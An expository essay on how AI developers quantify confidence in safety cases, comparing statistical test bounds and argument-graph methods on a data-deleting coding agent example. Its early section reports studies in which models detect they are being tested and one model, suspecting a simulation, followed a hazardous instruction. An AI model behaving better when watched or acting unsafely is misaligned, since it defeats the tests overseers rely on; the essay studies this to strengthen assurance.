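Strong dependence between test results can make extra tests useless. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses the example of a protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands. If the first test result determines all the others, a system that misses this target can still pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

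Salako and Zhao also calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the beliefs of an assessor who thinks there is a 5% chance that successive results are positively correlated. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. A very long clean run may mean that the tests are too easy or that failures are going undetected. This is a worst-case calculation, so a reasonable assessor might stay more confident. Still, it shows that more clean results can justify suspicion, whereas adding another supporting report to an argument graph never counts against the claim.

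Test tasks may also differ from real use. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble real users' queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may be closer to what attackers send. But without an argument connecting the tests to actual use, a clean result doesn't bound the failure rate after release.

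Another problem is that an AI model, unlike a nuclear protection system, may recognise the test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked twelve models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. The study didn't measure whether models behave differently when they recognise a test.

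The evidence on whether models act on a suspicion that they are being tested is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others. But *SayDo* finds no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be "correct", then followed the hazardous instruction. The gap between the two rates could also arise because some tasks both look more like tests and are easier to handle safely.

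If a model does behave better whenever it notices a test, noticing the test is a shared cause of all 300 clean results, so running 30,000 trials of the same sort wouldn't help.

### Putting the number inside the claim

One reply to these problems is to make the number part of the claim. The developer claims, with 95% confidence, that the agent deletes data in fewer than 1% of tasks involving customers' data, rather than claiming that it is safe with that data. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this approach when the goal is to justify a quantity such as reliability. The evidence supports the claim "no failures in 300 trials", and the developer uses a statistical theory to derive the bound from that claim.

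Reviewers can attack the theory's assumptions as premises: that the tasks are independent and represent real use, that the checker catches every deletion, and that the agent behaves the same way outside the test. Labels suit these disputes much better, because an objection to an assumption comes with a reason that someone can answer. When an objection succeeds, the developer can often replace the claim with a weaker one.

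| What the reviewers establish | What the 300 trials support |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | A rate below 1.0% |
| The checker missed one deletion | A rate below 1.6% |
| The tasks are variations on twelve templates, with ρ = 0.1 | A rate below roughly 3.3% |
| The agent behaves better when it recognises a test | No bound on the rate in real use |

In *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a method for evaluating AI raised no false alarms on 20 components, which puts the false-alarm rate below 13.9% with 95% confidence. The team had set a tolerance of 20% in advance, so it accepted the result, but only for components like those it had tested. Setting the tolerance first matters because a team could otherwise choose one that its results already meet.

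Reviewers should settle the statistical method in advance too. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that the paper describes as very conservative. For 300 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 7.1% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation gives 1.0%. The paper also stresses that any such certificate leaves some chance that the true rate exceeds the limit, which regulators have to accept explicitly.

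If a safety case contains twenty independent bounds, each at 95% confidence, the chance that all twenty are correct may be only 36%. The team can fix this by requiring 99.75% confidence for each bound, which keeps the chance of any error to at most 5% even if the errors are related. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, each claim then needs 597 trials without a failure instead of 299. The extra testing is modest, but someone has to do the calculation, because accept-or-reject labels don't show that it is needed.

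Pollock similarly suggested resolving the lottery paradox by accepting only that each ticket will very probably lose. Prakken objects that we would then have to rewrite many other defeasible rules in the same way, since they also rest on what is usually true. This rewriting has a practical limit in a safety case, because the developer can count deletions but has no comparable data on whether managers under pressure would take a profitable model offline.

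### Closing the logical case first

In Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the team first settles the logical case, including its defeaters and the weight of its evidence, and only then calculates confidence in the top claim. This order prevents a high score in one part of the case from hiding a fatal flaw in another.

In the 300-trial example, Good's measure of evidential weight (to base 10) is about 1.3 when we compare an agent that never deletes data with one that deletes data in 1% of tasks. It is only 0.01 when the second agent deletes data in 1 in 10,000 tasks. A team could reasonably accept the trials as evidence against the higher rate and reject them as evidence against the lower one, but it would still have to choose the cut-off.

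Bloomfield and Rushby also show how confidence from the rest of the case can strengthen test results:

failure rate = (1 − confidence that the system has no critical fault) × (failure rate if it has one)

The clean trials put the failure rate at about 1% if the agent has a fault. If the design and other evidence justify 90% confidence that it has no fault, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. With 99% confidence, it is about 1 in 10,000. This would save tens of thousands of trials, but developers of AI models rarely have such strong reasons to believe that an agent has no fault.

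Even with 90% confidence, the trials can support predictions about only a limited number of future tasks. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a related result that requires more than one clean trial for every ten tasks the developer wants assurance for, so 300 trials cover fewer than 3,000 tasks. A popular coding agent might complete that many within minutes. For aircraft, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest starting with a small fleet and using each period of safe operation to justify the next. A staged release could work the same way for an AI agent, provided the developer doesn't replace the model between stages.

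The strict order becomes awkward when an objection is plausible but unproven. Suppose reviewers think there is a 5% chance that the agent recognises the tests and behaves better in them. That possibility is too serious to dismiss as a minor doubt, so the case stays open and its top claim is unsupported. The Assurance 2.0 software lets users manually lower the confidence in a disputed claim, but they have to decide by how much.

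For the 300 trials, it is better to put the number inside the claim, because the person approving the release can then see what the tests showed and on what assumptions. Reviewers still have to accept or reject each assumption, though, and if they have a 5% doubt about one, they face the same choice between ignoring the doubt and rejecting the bound.

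## Argument graphs that carry numbers

Reviewers who think there is a 5% chance that an agent recognises its tests need somewhere to record that number. Researchers in argumentation and in safety engineering have proposed many ways to attach numbers to an argument graph, and these can give very different answers from the same inputs. A small version of the data-deletion case brings out the differences:

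- **C**: The agent deletes customers' data in fewer than 1% of tasks.
- **S**: It completed 300 trials without a deletion.
- **O1**: The tasks were too easy.
- **O2**: The checking program misses some deletions.

S supports C, while O1 and O2 attack it. Reviewers give each objection a 0.3 chance of being right. (Strictly, the objections attack the reasoning from S to C, but C has no other support, so its label comes out the same.)

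### Probabilities of arguments

The **constellations approach** treats the graph itself as uncertain. Its inputs are the probability that each argument belongs in the graph and any dependence between them. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, outline the calculation. One lists every possible graph with its probability, works out which arguments each graph accepts, and adds up the probabilities of the graphs that accept C. If S is certain, there are four graphs:

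| Objections in the graph | Label of C | Probability if independent | Probability if they always occur together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | in | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| O1 only | out | 0.21 | 0 |
| O2 only | out | 0.21 | 0 |
| Both | out | 0.09 | 0.30 |

C stands with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if the objections are independent, 0.7 if they always occur together, and 0.4 if they never do. The method can also represent partial dependence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the contractor misunderstood the database, which would make both objections right, and that otherwise each is right independently with a 12.5% chance. Each objection still has a probability of 0.3, but C stands with probability 0.8 × 0.875² ≈ 0.61.

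The graph can also include small doubts and replies to objections. Adding the 5% doubt about test recognition as a third independent objection lowers the probability that C stands from 0.49 to 0.47. Without that third objection, if a reply to O1 has an even chance of being sound, O1 succeeds with probability 0.15 and C stands with probability 0.85 × 0.7, or about 0.60.

The result is the probability that the argument for C survives. The probability that C is true may be higher, since an agent that passed easy tests may still be safe. The calculation can also be slow, because 20 uncertain objections produce more than a million possible graphs.

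The **epistemic approach** keeps the graph fixed and assigns each argument a degree of belief. The graph limits which combinations of beliefs are reasonable. A common condition is that belief in an argument and belief in its attacker can't add up to more than 1, so belief in C can be at most 0.7. An optional second condition requires belief in C to be at least 1 minus the total belief in its attackers, which is 0.4 here. These two limits match the constellations results for objections that always occur together and never occur together, respectively.

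This approach works best as a check on what people already think. A manager who is 90% sure of the argument for C but gives O1 a 30% chance has to revise one of the two numbers. The manager could still be 90% sure the agent is safe for some other reason, but would have to add that reason to the graph.

### Strengths

A quantitative bipolar framework gives every argument an initial strength between 0 and 1, then adjusts it for the argument's supporters and attackers. One widely studied rule is DF-QuAD, short for Discontinuity-Free Quantitative Argumentation Debate. It first compares the two sides:

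π = ∏(1 − strength of each attacker) − ∏(1 − strength of each supporter)

An empty product counts as 1. If τ is the argument's initial strength, its final strength is

- τ × (1 + π) if π is zero or negative;
- τ + (1 − τ) × π if π is positive.

Let C start at 0.5, S have strength 0.8 and each objection have strength 0.3. Then π = 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.29, and C ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.645.

C's score of 0.645 is not the probability that C is true or that its argument survives. The formula has no input for dependence between the objections, so C gets 0.645 whether or not both rest on the same misunderstanding. Support can also cancel an attack completely. Alfano and colleagues point out that if C, S and both objections all start at 1, C stays at 1, although both objections are fully accepted. Grounded semantics would label C out.

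Other formulas give different strengths for the same graph. The table shows the results of several that Alfano and colleagues review or propose, with C again starting at 0.5.

| Formula | C if S has strength 0.8 | C if S has strength 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.645 | 0.520 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.550 | 0.488 |
| Euler-based | 0.534 | 0.492 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.519 | 0.499 |
| Modified quadratic energy (2026) | 0.500 | 0.500 |

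In the last column, DF-QuAD puts C above its starting point and three of the others put it below. If a team approved claims with a strength above 0.5, its choice of formula would determine whether C was approved. Alfano and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a graph for which they report results from 0.19 to 0.62. The highest figure seems to be a mistake, since the formula they give for it yields about 0.35.

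The modified formula is meant to reflect how evenly supporters and attackers balance. In its designers' example, every argument starts at full strength. Two attackers alone reduce the claim's strength to 0.2, but with five more attackers and five supporters, one version of the formula returns 0.9. That may suit a debate about the effect of AI on jobs, but in a safety case it would mean accepting a claim with seven unanswered objections because the developer had also filed five favourable reports.

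Strengths are more useful for seeing which objections matter. In the small case under DF-QuAD, removing one objection raises C from 0.645 to 0.75, and removing both raises it to 0.90, more than twice the gain. *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (Naudot, Brännström and colleagues, 2026) studies such joint effects and gives an example under the quadratic energy formula in which two arguments each lower a claim's strength alone but raise it together. Reviewers who assess objections one at a time could therefore misjudge even whether the objections together raise or lower a claim's strength.

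### Doubts that add up

Safety engineers usually start from confidence in a claim and calculate upward from the evidence. In Assurance 2.0, the team must resolve the defeaters first, so the two objections have to become premises: "the tasks were hard enough" and "the checker catches every deletion". Suppose the team's confidence in each is 0.7, and its confidence in S is 0.8. The **sum of doubts** adds the three doubts:

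doubt in C ≤ 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.8

Confidence in C is therefore at least 0.2, however the premises depend on each other. If they are independent, multiplying their confidences gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.39, as in the constellations approach.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend either calculation for general use. Both give very low values near the top of a large case, and neither takes account of why a claim has several subclaims. In their new method, the formula depends on why the claim has several subclaims. The table compares the new method's results with those of the older formulas for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

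| How the subclaims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | Product of confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of conditional confidences | 0.76 |
| Each covers a separate, equal part of the problem | Average | 0.85 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Highest confidence | 0.90 |
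| Each removes doubts about the same claim independently | Product of doubts, subtracted from 1 | 0.997 |

The remaining doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. (The third row needs extra inputs, 0.89 for the second subclaim given the first and 0.95 for the third given both.) The main task is therefore to decide how the subclaims relate. Bloomfield and Rushby revisit the 2025 claim that a developer can take a model offline within a week of a new type of attack. The original team was 48% confident in detection, 81% in revising the safety case and 56% in removal. Summing the doubts gives an overall confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives 21.8%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the product is exactly right here, because the later steps are defined on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

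Averaging the subclaims' probabilities is correct if exactly one of several situations will arise, such as the next task being in one of three programming languages. But a claim that the developer has dealt with every hazard can't be more probable than its least probable subclaim, and the average is almost always higher than that.

### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. Dempster–Shafer theory separates these two cases by letting an assessor leave part of their belief uncommitted. In the small case, S could put 0.8 on "C is true" and leave 0.2 uncommitted, while each objection puts 0.3 on "C is false" and leaves 0.7 uncommitted. Dempster's rule multiplies these amounts, discards the share in which the sources contradict each other, and rescales the rest. This gives a belief of 0.66 in C and a plausibility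 of 0.83, where plausibility is 1 minus the belief that C is false.

The rescaling has a large effect, because before it only 0.39 of the mass supports C and 0.41 is contradiction. Yager's rule, a common alternative, treats the contradiction as uncommitted instead of discarding it, which gives a belief of 0.39 and a plausibility of 0.90. Both calculations also wrongly count the objections as evidence against C, since easy tasks are no evidence that the agent deletes data. It would be better to let the objections weaken S, leaving 0.39 on "C is true" and the other 0.61 uncommitted.

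*Uncertainty Elicitation and Propagation in GSN Models of Assurance Cases* applies the theory to GSN. It adds a logical description of how the elements relate, which it uses to justify the choice of formula, and a procedure for getting the inputs from experts. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory is plausible for judging how evidence bears on a claim but poorly suited to the logical steps higher up in the argument. They also take the large number of rival combination rules as a sign that researchers haven't settled the details.

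#### Opinions from counts

**Subjective logic** uses three numbers that add up to 1. With r pieces of evidence for a proposition and s against it,

- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W is usually 2, and a larger W makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence accumulates. After 300 clean trials, belief is 0.993, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.007. If one of those trials had a deletion, belief would fall slightly to 0.990 and disbelief would rise to 0.003.

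However, the opinion computed from these counts is about whether the agent will complete its next task without a deletion, while C is about the underlying deletion rate. The same trials provide barely any evidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, so using 0.993 as the belief in that claim would be badly overconfident.

Suppose reviewers have ten observations about each of three premises, with eight in favour of S and seven in favour of each of the other two. Combining the three as independent premises gives a belief of 0.31, a disbelief of 0.53 and an uncertainty of 0.15. With a thousand observations in the same proportions, belief is 0.39, disbelief is 0.61 and there is almost no uncertainty. Reviewers can see from this comparison whether more evidence would help.

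*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) extends subjective logic to a whole GSN argument. Each goal, assumption and piece of evidence has an opinion, and each link has an operator that passes opinions upward. One operator in effect multiplies the opinions on subclaims that must all hold, a matching "or" operator combines alternatives, and another fuses independent evidence for the same claim, which reduces uncertainty. Each link also needs two opinions of its own, one for how far to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and one for how far to believe it if the premise is false.

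In the worked example, belief in each link's conclusion is 0.95 when its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence, belief in the top goal is only 0.86. With more realistic evidence, belief in the top goal falls to 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty.

The example also assumes that if a premise is false, so is the conclusion. Herd and colleagues call this conservative, but it is the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Setting the second opinion to complete uncertainty would avoid it. The semantics covers support and context but not attacks. Several of its operators also need independent evidence, which Herd and colleagues admit is often lacking when metrics share a dataset or model.

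#### Adding defeaters

Two of the same researchers, Herd and Kelly, had worked on attacks a year earlier with co-authors including Diemert. *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (Herd, Kelly et al., 2025) formalises defeaters and shows how belief, disbelief and uncertainty pass through an argument that contains them, so that a defeater can weaken a claim to varying degrees. A method that combined this work with the 2026 semantics would cover most of what a GSN diagram with objections contains.

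*Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence, expresses confidence as fuzzy sets, which allow partial membership in a category such as "high confidence". It also treats the credibility of a defeater as a matter of degree. Users write their own formulas for combining confidence, and these may not treat defeaters sensibly, so *Certus* checks them against twelve rules before it computes anything. A similar check would be useful for any tool that lets users adjust confidence by hand.

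In *Subjective Logic and Arguing with Evidence*, Oren, Norman and Preece built an argumentation framework on subjective logic, with argument schemes and a burden of proof. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to systems already in operation. For the coding agent, this would mean updating the opinion as customers' tasks succeed or fail.

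### Testing the methods by counterexample

A formula can look reasonable on the example its inventors chose and fail on a slightly different one. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for such failures in twelve proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent dependence as a graph of conditional probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced each published example where they could, then changed it while keeping the inventors' formulas and similar inputs.

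They found implausible results for nine of the twelve proposals. They could reproduce no worked example from two of the others, and the last proposal's example was unsuitable for making counterexamples. The failures took three main forms, and some proposals failed in more than one way.

In six proposals, favourable evidence could hide unfavourable evidence. One test applied a Dempster–Shafer method to a system with 21 hazards. Changing the evidence about one hazard from mostly favourable to strongly unfavourable lowered the top claim's score only from 0.801 to 0.765, which still counted as acceptable.

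Three proposals were sensitive to how the analyst divided the hazards. In the same example, merging 19 of the well-supported hazards into one lowered the score from 0.765 to 0.079, although the system and the evidence had not changed.

The third group also had faults. Under one method, a hazard log by two incompetent engineers could get a very high score, because one question was only whether information about their competence existed. In a Bayesian network, cutting confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in the system's safety only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

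The same approach works on methods that Graydon and Holloway didn't test. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with an initial strength of 0.5, twenty supporting reports of strength 0.8 and one objection of strength 0.9 ends at 0.55, so it gains strength despite the objection. Grounded labels pass the first two kinds of test, because one failed premise defeats a claim however many sound premises it has. They would fail the test with the engineers, since nobody has attacked the hazard log.

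Few of the proposals had any empirical support. In one experiment, 31 master's students assessed short arguments, and the method's results differed from their judgements by about as much as the students' repeated judgements differed from each other. But the researchers had used the students' answers to calibrate the method. In a survey about another method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this is evidence only that the method appealed to them. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such a method to decide whether to put a critical system into service until research shows that its results are trustworthy.

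#### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby answer that these methods try to judge an argument's soundness and strength at the same time. In Assurance 2.0, a team would reject the hazard with strongly unfavourable evidence during the logical review and never reach the calculation. They consider the objection about dividing hazards contrived, because a division should follow natural boundaries, and confidence in each part should change if someone redraws the boundaries. For the incomplete list of hazards, their formula multiplies by confidence in the list. It gives 89.9% when that confidence is 99.9%, and would give about 0.1% when it is 0.1%.

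Reviewing the logic first prevents the worst results, and it would help most other methods too, but it doesn't show that the numbers calculated afterwards are accurate. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples has the kind of problem that Graydon and Holloway looked for. A team is 95% confident in a claim because of testing and 90% confident because of a separate analysis of the code. If the two are independent, confidence rises to 99.5%. The team is only 90% sure that they are independent, so the method multiplies by 0.9 and gets 89.5%. Adding the code analysis has made the team less confident than testing alone did. Even if the analysis added nothing, the tests would still justify 95%, so the answer should be about 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or 99%.

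The example is easy to repair, but it shows why worked examples are weak evidence for a formula. Graydon and Holloway propose stronger tests: whether different people get similar results with the same method, whether acceptable variations in an argument leave the result roughly unchanged, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test is the most important, but it is also the hardest to carry out because accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential.

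### Comparing the methods

| Method | What people must supply | Dependence | Defeaters | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellations | The probability that each argument belongs in the graph | Exact if someone specifies it | Attacks and replies, through the graph | Follows from probability theory, given the inputs |
| Epistemic | Degrees of belief | Gives limits when unknown | Each attack limits belief in its target | Logical consistency only |
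| DF-QuAD and its rivals | An initial strength for each argument | None | Attacks lower strength, but support can offset them | Formal principles and examples |
| Sum of doubts | Confidence in each premise | Safe under any dependence | Must be resolved first | A valid lower bound, often too low |
| Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 method | Confidence, and how the subclaims relate | A different formula for each relation | Must be resolved first | Worked examples |
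| Dempster–Shafer | Belief for, against and uncommitted | Dempster's rule assumes independence | As contrary evidence in some versions | Counterexamples to several versions, and one student experiment |
| Subjective logic | Evidence counts or expert opinions, and two opinions for each link | Independence for most operators, with averaging for dependent evidence | Added in 2025 | Worked examples, and a counterexample to an early version |

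None of these methods has yet been shown to predict which systems fail. According to fortiss, AutoFOCUS, the tool that counts defeaters, uses the early version of subjective logic listed in the last row.

All of these methods need numerical inputs that are hard to get. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* notes that only one of the 19 practitioners in Diemert's interviews spoke well of numerical methods. That practitioner had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could give useful estimates, but experts have much less experience to draw on for frontier models. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the inputs to their Bayesian example as "plucked from the air" and value the example mainly for exploring how the parts of an argument affect each other.

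Teams can avoid some of the guesswork by comparing arguments without numbers. Yamagata and Matsuno prove in *Algebraic Approach for Confidence Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that a second line of argument increases confidence under certain conditions. The main condition is that each line has some evidence the other lacks. In their example, from a simulation of tissue growth, both lines rely on expert opinion, so the second may add nothing. A safety team could apply the same check to two test reports from one contractor.

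For a release decision, the most defensible use of numbers is to keep the attacks in the graph and calculate the range of probabilities for C over the possible dependences between objections. If S is certain and each objection has a probability of 0.3, the range for C is 0.4 to 0.7. If the company requires 0.95, C falls short whether or not the objections are independent, so the team needn't settle that question. Ruling out O1 alone would leave C at only 0.7, so the team has to investigate both objections. Reducing each to 0.02 would give C a probability of at least 0.96, however the two are related.
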